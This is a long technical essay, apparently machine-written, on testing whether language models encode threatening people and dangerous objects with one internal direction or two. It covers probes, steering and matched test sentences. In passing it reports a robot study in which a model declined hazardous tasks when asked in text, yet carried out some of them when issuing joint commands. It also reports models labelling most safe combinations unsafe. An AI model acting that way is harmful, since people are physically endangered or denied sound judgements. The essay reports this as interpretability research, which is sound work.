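# Whether language models represent threatening people and dangerous objects in the same way, and how to test it

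## What it means for two threat judgements to share a representation

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Such models can distinguish safe situations from at least two kinds of unsafe ones. Person threat is the judgement that someone is hostile or intends harm. Object danger is the judgement that a thing or physical situation can cause harm without anyone intending it. Whether a model uses one internal signal for both judgements or a separate signal for each is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

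The sentences "The man by the door has held a grudge against Anna for years" and "The pan of oil has been on the lit stove since Anna went upstairs" both describe a threat. A model has good reason to treat them alike, because in ordinary prose both lead to similar continuations (a warning, a sense of dread, someone hurrying), and a single caution signal would help to predict all of these. But the man has an aim, and he can change his mind, hide what he wants or follow Anna into another room. The oil can do none of these things, and someone can end the danger by covering the pan and turning off the stove. A model can therefore predict the rest of either story better if it keeps track of which kind of threat is involved. Psychologists debate a similar question about people in terms of modules, which are mechanisms specialised for one kind of problem.

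### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and that list is the activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the sum for token t at layer l as

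h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

where the attention term brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. By the full stop of the sentence about the man, then, the activation can carry information about the grudge as well as the door.

A list of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Most methods for studying threat assume that the property increases as the point moves along some direction. In the usual formulation, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out, the strength of a concept is the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, meaning how far the point lies along it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of this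 assumption, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version that covers all or nearly all features. The threat question needs only the weak version. Even then, directions can drift from layer to layer, and the directions for different properties are rarely at exact right angles.

The simplest way to find a threat direction in a model's activations is the difference of means. An experimenter averages the activations for many sentences about hostile people and subtracts the average for sentences about harmless people, then does the same for dangerous and harmless objects.

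d(person) = mean(hostile people) − mean(harmless people)

d(object) = mean(dangerous things) − mean(safe things)

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the sentence threatening if the total passes a threshold. The weights also form an arrow, so a difference of means can be used as the weights. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random threatening item above a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

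The directions d(person) and d(object) can be drawn as two arrows from the same point. If they point the same way, their cosine similarity is 1, and a step towards "hostile man" is also a step towards "burning oil". If one points east and the other north, their cosine similarity is 0, and moving east brings you no further north. An arrow pointing north-east has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of them. The formula is cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and |a| is the length of a.

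### Four things that "shared" can mean

Someone who claims that the two judgements share a representation may be claiming any of the following.

- Transfer: a probe trained on person threat also sorts dangerous things from safe ones, without any retraining.
- Same direction: the two arrows coincide, apart from measurement error.
- Joint control: changing the activation along one direction changes both judgements.
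- Same circuit: the same components and connections inside the model compute both.

A probe trained on people can work on things even when the two threat directions are far enough apart to look like separate signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only general caution, ill will and physical hazard matter. Hostile people differ from harmless ones by (3, 4, 0) on these three dimensions, dangerous things differ from safe ones by (3, 0, 4), and individual sentences vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The cosine between the two directions is 9/25, or 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. Along the person probe's direction, dangerous and safe things still differ by 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 standard deviations, all of it from the caution dimension, which gives the probe an AUROC of about 0.90 on things.

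Real activations behave in a similar way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in several domains and tested each probe on the other domains. Ordinary cosine similarity between probes accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, accounted for 98%. The measures differed because the data filled fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the entries in each probe's direction were noise that did not affect the classification.

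Two arrows may also coincide without giving joint control. To test control, experimenters intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, and ablation removes the activation's component along it:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u is d scaled to length 1

There is some theoretical reason to expect that the same direction in a model's activations can be used both to read a concept and to change it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a formal account that links the two uses through a suitable definition of angle. In practice, a direction that works for reading often doesn't work for changing, because later layers may never use what a probe can decode, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct,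 a Google model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and again by their influence on the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

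The same could easily happen with threat. The word "careful" tends to appear soon after mentions of a grudge or hot oil, and both directions might only encode that the word is likely to come soon. Steering along them would then fill the output with "careful" without changing the model's judgements of the man and the pan. Probes can also miss activations that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the count, though probes could recover little from them.

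Joint control does not establish a common circuit. If a burglar alarm and a smoke detector are wired to one bell, cutting the bell's wire silences both, even though they detect different things. Similarly, a model could have one set of components that detects ill will and another that detects heat near oil, both adding to a single caution signal in a later layer. Steering that signal would shift both judgements. Only disabling the earlier components, one set at a time, would show that the recognition happens in two places.

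The four claims also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. Joint control, for example, can hold where the directions differ. The clearest evidence comes from research on refusal, a model's declining to do what a user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. Two directions may therefore differ even if steering along either one makes a model urge caution.

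### Three hypotheses

Three accounts of how a model represents threat are worth testing. The model may have one signal for anything that can do harm, separate signals for people and things, or a shared part with additions specific to each. The invented example with three dimensions fits the third account.

| What to measure | One common signal | Two separate signals | Common part plus specific parts |
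|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from one kind to the other | Nearly as good as within a kind | Near guessing | Better than guessing, worse than within a kind |
| Cosine of the two directions | Near 1, allowing for noise | Near 0 | In between |
| Probes after removal of whatever the two kinds share | Both fail | Both still work | Each works on its own kind; transfer falls to guessing |
| Steering | Either direction shifts both judgements | Each direction shifts its own judgement only | The common part shifts both, a specific part shifts one |

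Valence (how good or bad something is, whether or not it is dangerous) complicates the interpretation of every row. Hostile men and burning oil are both bad, so a valence direction would produce transfer and a positive cosine even in a model with no signal for danger itself.

The closest precedent favours a mixture of common and domain-specific directions. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four. The same probes barely beat chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, so there was a common direction that the single-domain probes had missed. After removing the common directions, they still found others that worked in one domain and almost nowhere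 else. Poor transfer from person threat to object danger would therefore be weak evidence against a common direction, and good transfer would be weak evidence against specific ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the pattern may extend to other concepts, such as intent, but they did not test this.

The reasons a model gives can also help show whether two threat judgements share a representation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Steering along the direction for either kind generally raised the refusal rate, strongly in Llama models and less so in Gemma, but the rationales in the output differed with the direction. An experimenter who steers along d(person) while the model processes the text about the pan should therefore check the explanation as well as the verdict "dangerous".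 If the explanation attributes the danger to someone leaving the oil there on purpose, steering has added ill will to a scene that had none, which is little evidence of a general danger signal.

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how language models represent threatening people and dangerous objects. The closest, *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), looks for a difference in hidden states between the risk of physical harm from a robot's actions and the risk in text that tries to get around a model's safety training.

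### Judging a threat, refusing a request, expressing fear

Much of the available evidence concerns refusal, but Zhao and colleagues show that a refusal is not a reliable sign that the model has judged something dangerous. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the best layers, steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. Yet the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1 on Llama2.

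The experimenters separated the harmfulness and refusal directions by their effects. They added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also the word a refusing model tends to produce. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness directions also varied more across categories of risk than the refusal directions did. Comparing person threat and object danger through refusals would therefore probably make the two look more alike than they are.

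Refusal also depends heavily on the form of the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gave seven frontier models harmful instructions for a simulated robot. Pooled across models, the refusal rate was 73% when the instruction came as a text request, 25% when the models had to write a control program, and 18–19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly. On a real arm, GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 hazardous tasks while issuing joint commands, and it completed the harm in 4. When asked beforehand whether it would carry out the same instructions, it declined all 15, and it declined none of 15 harmless ones. The model probably still assessed the tasks as hazardous when it was issuing the commands.

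A threat judgement can also be confused with fear. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used stories in which a character feels a given emotion to extract directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test message, a user had taken Tylenol, felt great and wanted more. When the dose in the message went from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, although nobody in the text was frightened. The researchers interpret this as an assessment of the situation. It does not show that the model feels anything, as Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), states explicitly.

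A direction named after an emotion may respond to danger, or it may respond to a character's fear even when there is no danger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or to someone in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other party in a conversation. Sentences for testing threat therefore have to separate danger from fear, for example by describing a toddler who laughs as she crawls towards an open well and a man who screams at a rubber spider.

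## Building matched sentences about people and objects

The basic test sentences fall into four groups, describing hostile people, harmless people, dangerous objects and safe objects. Each threatening sentence is paired with a safe one that differs from it as little as possible. The directions d(person) and d(object) are differences between averages, so they leave out what the paired sentences share but include any other differences along with the threat. The table gives eight invented examples.

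| Sentence | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Paul changed Anna's pills because he hoped she would die. | Hostile person | He intends harm |
| Paul changed Anna's pills because he feared she would die. | Harmless person | Same act, opposite aim |
| The bolt that holds the shelf above the cot has worked loose. | Dangerous thing | It can injure a baby, and nobody means it to |
| The bolt that holds the drawer beneath the cot has worked loose. | Safe thing | Same fault, but nothing can fall on anyone |
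| The guard dog has slipped its chain and is running at Anna. | Left out, kept for later tests | It attacks on purpose but is not a person |
| The man in Anna's kitchen has a knife in his hand. | Left out | He may be an intruder or the cook |
| The car coming towards Anna has a drunk driver at the wheel. | Left out, kept for later tests | A person causes the danger without meaning to |
| Somebody has cut the brake cable on Anna's bicycle. | Left out, kept for later tests | A hostile act has made a thing dangerous |

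The two matched sentences about Paul differ in one verb, and the hostile sentence has the more pleasant verb. A probe that only detects gloomy words would mark the other sentence as hostile.

The dog, the driver and the brake cable become useful once the two directions are fixed. By the definition of object danger, the drunk driver belongs with the pan of hot oil because he wishes nobody any harm. If he scores as high as Paul on the person direction, that direction probably measures blame or bad behavior rather than ill will. The knife example needs rewriting. A man slicing bread with a knife is harmless, and a man who has hidden a knife in his sleeve to use on Anna is hostile. These sentences make an acceptable matched pair because both men have knives.

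### One confound at a time

A confound is anything other than threat that differs between the threatening and the safe sentences. The most obvious is vocabulary, because threatening text often contains words such as "attack" and "dangerous". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones and got more than 98% accuracy on requests from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one set of these rewritten requests, a probe in Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% as harmless. The figure rose to 96% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. Single words also caused errors, with the probes raising false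 alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

The probes were trained on malicious requests in one style and ordinary requests in another, so their failure shows that the training data could be separated by style alone. It doesn't show whether the models also represent harm. The threat sentences can avoid a similar problem by using loaded words such as "attack" and "dangerous" equally often in the threatening and harmless versions (an attack of hay fever, a lecture on dangerous chemicals), or not at all.

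Sentence form can mislead a probe in the same way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. A probe in Llama-3.1-8B, trained on benchmark questions and chat messages, classified 94.5% of chat messages as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions. When the training data included both layouts under both labels, the error fell to 7.2%. Some of the improvement may be due to another shortcut, because all the real-use prompts came from one collection of chats, which the probe could have learned to recognise. Every sentence template in the threat set should therefore appear in all four cells, and the items in each cell should come from several sources.

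The person and object sets differ by design in animacy, which is whether something is alive. This difference cancels within each pair because the two sentences share a subject, such as Paul. But it can return if the hostile people act while the harmless ones sit still, or if the dangerous objects move while the safe ones don't, because movement is a cue to life. Each cell therefore needs the same mix of still and moving subjects. It also helps to include one potential victim, one other person and one object in every sentence, for example by putting the loose shelf in Paul's hallway.

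Topic is easier to control. Hostile people appear mostly in crime stories and dangerous objects in kitchens and workshops, but an experimenter can write one item per cell for each scene. In a ferry scene, for example, Paul intends either to push Anna overboard or to photograph her, and the rail she is leaning on is either rusted through or newly painted.

Twins usually have almost the same length, but unpaired sentences may not. In Devbunova's raw data, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message 113. She divided the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin. Length also matters between the person set and the object set. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes across 40 datasets and finds that accuracy is related to how similar two datasets are in sentence length and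 vocabulary, although similarity alone does not explain the probes' success. Poor transfer from people to objects might therefore reflect only differences in length and vocabulary. A fair comparison is transfer between two object sets that differ as much in these respects, such as kitchen hazards and road hazards.

The sentences about people and objects should match in how severe, how likely and how soon the harm would be, and in how hard they are to judge. If the hostile people mostly plan murder and the dangerous objects mostly cause bruises, the two directions may differ only because the harms do. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had seven models plan 12,279 robot tasks and sorted the tasks by how many models failed to avoid the danger. Breaches of privacy and social norms made up 15.7% of the easiest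 tasks and 42.5% of the hardest. This suggests that a model may find social dangers harder to notice than physical ones, although these breaches are not threats from people. A probe for threatening people might then score badly because its sentences are harder to judge.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded who or what was at risk in each task, and the threat set should include this information too. A hostile person usually has a victim in mind, whereas hot oil endangers anyone near it, so an experimenter can vary who is at risk (Anna, a child or the user) across blocks, with equal numbers of sentences in every cell. The potential victim should show no reaction, because fear would be another confound.

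Unpleasantness is the hardest property to match, because almost every threat is unpleasant. Two further cells therefore describe unpleasant but harmless situations, one for people ("The man at the table has just buried his wife") and one for objects ("The shirt on the chair has a wine stain down the front"). A stained shirt is much less unpleasant than burning oil, so the object cell also needs more upsetting examples, such as damp that has ruined the only photographs of Anna's mother. Subtracting the average for these sentences, instead of the average for safe ones, removes much of the unpleasantness from the threat direction before any statistical removal of valence.

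Threats are also more agitating than grief. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*) repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' extraction of emotion directions in two small open models, using stories that the same two models had written. The main axis of variation followed human ratings of valence, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The next axis followed arousal (how exciting or agitating something is), but the correlation depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's and only about 0.2 with Apertus's. The control cells therefore need some exciting but harmless items, such as a man sprinting for a train or an alarm clock ringing. It would also be wise to have several people and several models write the sentences, and to check that the resulting directions agree.

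### Danger that depends on a combination

Word lists can't remove every cue, since "knife" alone suggests danger. A stronger remedy is to make the label depend on a combination of words, none of which predicts it alone. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot that puts a knife on a table creates a danger only if a child is nearby.

*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* builds its test set on this principle. It starts from 48 household objects and 38 places to put them. A combination counts as unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place together trigger a mechanism listed in a hand-written table, such as ignition, a pressure burst or contamination. The researchers kept 650 combinations, chosen so that every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe ones. They turned these into 10,000 sentences, using six sentence frames and eight endings that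 both labels share. PJB-2K is a fixed sample of 2,000 of these sentences, but the scores below come from the full pool.

Counting words fails on such a set. Suppose four sentences place a sealed glass bottle of water or a spray can in a freezer or on a radiator. The bottle may burst in the freezer and the can may burst on the radiator, but the other two combinations are safe. Each object and each place appears in one dangerous sentence and one safe one, so only a model that combines the object with the place can tell which sentences are dangerous.

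The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using two ways of splitting the sentences into training and test data. A random split can put sentences about the same combination in both sets. The stricter split tests the probe only on combinations that were not in its training data.

| AUROC on the 10,000 sentences | Random split | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.497 | 0.254 |
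| Probe at layer 25 | 0.905 | 0.718 |
| Probe at layer 25, physically meaningless labels | 0.735 | 0.398 |

In the random split, word counts do no better than guessing, and neither does a probe on the embedding layer (0.500), where each token's vector does not yet depend on the surrounding words. The layer-25 probe scored 0.905, but this is misleading. The researchers also trained a probe on labels they had reassigned among the combinations, which kept the labels balanced but made them physically meaningless. That probe still scored 0.735, which it could only have done by memorising combinations.

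The scores below 0.5 in the last column are a side effect of the balancing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spray can occurs in four dangerous combinations and four safe ones. If the experimenter holds out a dangerous one, three dangerous combinations and four safe ones remain for training, so "spray can" becomes a weak sign of safety and the classifier ranks the held-out combination wrongly. The right comparison for 0.718 is therefore 0.398, the score for meaningless labels under the same conditions. The gap is large, but 0.718 may be slightly too high because the researchers chose layer 25 for its top score in the random split.

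The equivalent sentences about people vary both the person and the circumstance. The sentry at a bridge is either a royalist or a rebel, and Anna is carrying a letter from either the king or the exiled general. The royalist is her enemy if the letter comes from the general, and the rebel is her enemy if it comes from the king. If the sentences used the phrases "a royalist sentry" and "a royalist letter", the repeated word would mark the safe combinations, and a model could detect the repetition without representing loyalty.

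A table of motives can do for people what the table of physical mechanisms does for objects. Loyalty can be one entry, and inheritance could be another. In the inheritance sentences, Paul gains only if a will is upheld or only if it is thrown out, and Anna is about to swear that it is genuine or that it is forged. Paul is hostile when her testimony would hurt his interests. Each person in the set should be hostile in half of the combinations and harmless in the other half. This balance also controls for stereotypes, because associating soldiers or ex-convicts with violence won't improve a probe's accuracy if they are harmless as often as they are hostile.

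The model has to infer the threat in these combinations before it can represent it, so a low score may reflect a failed inference rather than a missing threat signal. It is therefore better to estimate the two directions from the plainer matched sentences and use the combinations to check that the directions follow threat and not vocabulary.

### Changing only a number

Some templates can keep every word the same. In the Tylenol message that Sofroniew and colleagues used, only the dose changed. Similar templates are easy to write for both kinds of threat:

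- Paul has driven past Anna's house N times tonight.
- The lift holds eight people at most, and Anna is in it with N others.

In both, a larger number means more danger, so a probe could respond to large numbers alone. Each kind therefore also needs templates in which a larger number means less danger, such as "Paul, who has sworn to kill Anna, will be in prison for another N years" and "Anna's lorry weighs 12 tonnes, and the bridge ahead can carry N." A few more should include a number that doesn't affect the danger, such as how many paper clips are in Paul's drawer.

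These templates can also show where a signal changes. A signal that tracks danger should rise sharply when the lift goes over its limit and hardly at all between two people and five. A signal that tracks quantity would rise steadily with the number of people.

### Checks that should fail

A probe that works on a model with random weights must be using the wording, because such a model has learned nothing about grudges or hot oil. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harmful request, including violence and privacy violation, already had AUROCs around 0.9 at or near initialisation. Rewriting the test requests in different vocabulary lowered the AUROCs for some categories to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints, but those for violence and privacy violation stayed close to the maximum.

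The scores showed the expected pattern, near chance in the untrained model and rising with training, only when the harmless examples were the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues, which have the same grammar and length as the harmful ones. When paraphrases replaced these harmless prompts, scores were again high early in training, which suggests that sentence structure was a cue as well as vocabulary.

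Before comparing d(person) with d(object), an experimenter should run a word-count classifier, a probe on the embedding layer and a probe on an untrained copy of the model. All three should score at chance on a random split of the balanced combinations. They may score above chance on ordinary twins, which use different words such as "shelf above" and "drawer beneath". How far above chance they score shows how much of a later score the wording could explain.

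Shuffling the labels is a further check, but one shuffle isn't enough. For Olmo, the average over 20 shuffles was 0.51, but the spread between shuffles grew late in training, when the model's activations had become so orderly that even arbitrary labels could match some pattern in them.

### Ratings and held-out items

The person who writes a sentence is a poor judge of whether it is threatening. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) describes a rating procedure that would suit the threat set. Four to seven people rated each of 1,633 pairs, made up of a sentence and a person or group it mentions, for trust, sociability and competence on a scale from −3 to +3. Raters judged one quality at a time and had to pass attention checks. The researchers reviewed, and usually discarded, the work of anyone who got more than 20% of a sample of clear-cut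 sentences wrong. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence.

Trust is the closest of these to person threat, but the sentences are risky test items. They are social media posts, and 63% are about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, so a probe could learn political attitudes instead. Distrust is also broader than threat. A post accusing Clinton of lying and hiding her emails got the lowest trust score, though it doesn't suggest that she wants to hurt anyone. Ayesh and colleagues describe a better source, a list of more than 42,000 words and phrases with human ratings of warmth and trust. An experimenter can use it to write sentences about invented people. Its separate sociability scale suggests hard cases, such as a curt librarian who means well and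 a charming guest with bad intentions.

For the threat set, separate groups of raters could judge whether anyone in a sentence means harm, whether anything in it could injure someone without anybody meaning it, how severe the harm would be, how unpleasant the scene is, and how agitating it is. A sentence belongs in the hostile-person cell only if raters agree on a high score for intended harm and a low score for unintended harm. If they disagree about a sentence, as they probably would about the man with the knife, it should be dropped.

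Language models are a doubtful substitute for these raters. On PJB-2K, Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters labeled 71–89% of the safe combinations unsafe. The PJB-2K paper reports no completed set of human ratings for comparison, so we can't tell how often the models were overcautious and how often people would have agreed with them rather than with the table. If the model under study supplied the labels, a probe would only recover that model's own judgments.

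The test data should contain templates, people and objects that are absent from the training data. Otherwise, the test can miss a probe's failure to generalise. One probe that Wang and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on new requests from its training datasets, but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection. Holding out only combinations, as PJB-2K does, is a weaker test because the training data still include every object and every place in other pairings. A stricter test holds out some objects and some places entirely, and uses only sentences that pair a held-out object with a held-out place. The person set can do the same with sentries and letters. To test transfer from people to objects, the two sets should also use different scenes, so that a probe trained on sentences about the ferry is tested on sentences about the garage.

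The layer has to be chosen using only the training data. Error bars should be calculated over situations rather than sentences, because the 10,000 sentences in the pool describe only 650 situations, and fifteen phrasings of a fork in a microwave are not independent evidence.

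## Estimating the two directions and checking that they are stable

An experimenter runs every sentence through the model and saves the activations after each layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the activations for one token from each of a thousand sentences take up about 1.3 gigabytes, so there is little reason to save only some layers.

Before fitting anything, the experimenter sets aside whole scenes for testing, so if one sentence about the ferry is in the test data, the other three are too. Similarly, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, kept all prompts about a patient in the same part of the data. The experimenter chooses settings such as a probe's regularisation (a penalty on large weights) using items that are used for neither fitting nor testing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues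 (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted a probe for a model's preferences on 4,000 tasks, set the regularisation with another 1,000 and tested the probe on 1,000 more.

### Which token to read

A model processes text from left to right, so in "The bolt that holds the shelf above the cot has worked loose", the activation at "bolt" cannot reflect the danger. The activation at the last token can reflect it, but also carries information about that token. In one dataset from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A harmfulness direction read at the last token could therefore partly reflect whether an instruction ends in a word or in punctuation. To avoid this problem, the threat sentences should all be followed by the same closing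 sentence, such as "It was ten past four", so that the last few tokens are identical.

The alternative is to average over several tokens, as Tsatsos (2026) did with the last eight tokens of each prompt in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Averaging over the whole text seems to give less stable directions than using the final token, at least in English. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) estimated sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages. Depending on the model, cosines between English directions from separate sets of topics were 0.74–0.87 at the final token and 0.46–0.79 with whole-message averages. For threat sentences, a whole-sentence average would also include tokens that come before any sign of danger.

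### Three ways to fit a direction

The experimenter fits each direction separately, using only the training sentences about people for one and only those about things for the other. Let μ₊ be the average activation for the threatening sentences and μ₋ the average for the safe ones. Three estimators are common.

Difference of means: d = μ₊ − μ₋

Regularised logistic regression: the w and b that minimise ½|w|² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)))

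Linear discriminant analysis: w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here xᵢ is the activation for sentence i, and yᵢ is +1 if the sentence is threatening and −1 if it is safe. A smaller C penalizes large weights more strongly. S is the within-group covariance matrix, which measures how the entries of the activation vary together among sentences with the same label.

The difference of means estimates how the average activation moves when a threat is present. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis estimate which weighted sum best separates threatening sentences from safe ones, so their directions also depend on variation unrelated to threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry of the activation rises by 1 when a sentence is threatening and another does not change. Both entries also rise with the amount of action a sentence describes, so within each group they have a standard deviation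 of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). Linear discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away. The second entry gets a large weight, even though it carries no information about threat on its own, because subtracting some of it cancels much of the variation due to action. This raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that linear discriminant analysis and the difference of means give the same direction if the noise is equally large in every direction. Regularisation also makes the estimators' results more similar. With 8,192 entries and a few hundred sentences, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which of them logistic regression returns. As C shrinks towards zero, that direction approaches the difference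 of means. Linear discriminant analysis also needs regularisation, because S has no inverse when there are fewer sentences than entries. The usual solution is to add a constant to the diagonal of S, and a very large constant again gives the difference of means.

The angle between two directions can depend heavily on how they are estimated. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, the directions for physical and textual risk in Qwen2.5-3B were 75.9 degrees apart when estimated from probe weights (a cosine of 0.24) but 49.1 degrees apart when estimated from differences of means (a cosine of 0.65). In the 32-billion-parameter version, the angles were 71.9 degrees for probe weights and 67.7 degrees for differences of means. Much of the wide angle between probes was noise. When the researchers divided the unsafe examples at random, the two probes were still 60 degrees apart on average. Dividing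 the examples by type of risk gave 76 degrees, far outside the spread of the random divisions, so the types of risk did differ, but the raw angle exaggerates how much.

The difference of means is probably a better default than logistic regression for comparing directions. Said and colleagues fitted each method separately to two halves of their topics, and the difference of means agreed better across halves in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that they could test. For English in one small Gemma 4 model, the cosine between halves was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. However, they had chosen the layers to suit the difference of means, which may have widened the gap. Logistic regression is still useful for transfer tests, where only the scores matter.

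### One layer and one scale

The two directions should come from the same layer and token position, even though person threat might be easiest to read at layer 30 and object danger at layer 45. Even d(person) may change between those layers, so a difference between the two directions could partly reflect the choice of layer. Token position could have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took their harmfulness and refusal directions from different tokens, so the low cosine between them may partly reflect position.

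A fair way to choose a common layer is to fit both directions at every layer on some of the training scenes, score them on the remaining training scenes, and pick the layer with the highest average AUROC over the two kinds of threat. The choice should not depend on the cosine between the directions, because an experimenter could probably find a layer among the 80 whose cosine supports any hypothesis.

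Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests and chose their layers using only the training data. The chosen layer varied with which group of prompts was left out, from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. This variation is a good reason to report the cosine at every layer. The best layer for reading a property may also differ from the best layer for changing it. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues' preference probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23.

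A few entries of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine. Tsatsos measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned when developers trained a new model from an existing one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. After Tsatsos divided every entry by its standard deviation in the original model, the cosine averaged 0.82, with a 95% interval of only ±0.007.

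For the threat directions, the standard deviations should come from all the training sentences about people and things together, so that each entry is in the same units in both directions. Mahalanobis cosine similarity also accounts for how entries vary together, which dividing by standard deviations does not. Subtracting a common average from all the activations doesn't change either direction, because a constant cancels in a difference of means, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes.

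Software for logistic regression often works on standardised activations, zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ, where mⱼ is the average of entry j and sⱼ its standard deviation. If the fitted weights are vⱼ and the offset is c, the same score in raw units is

Σ vⱼzⱼ + c = Σ (vⱼ / sⱼ)xⱼ + (c − Σ vⱼmⱼ / sⱼ)

so the raw weight is wⱼ = vⱼ / sⱼ. A difference of means converts the other way. It is a movement through activation space, so the standardised value has to be *multiplied* by sⱼ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and that a probe's weights and a difference of means are both (1, 1) in standardised units. In raw units, the weights become (0.1, 2) and the difference of means becomes (10, 0.5). The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.10, although nothing about the data has changed. A probe for people should therefore never be compared with a difference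 of means for things.

### Would other sentences give the same direction?

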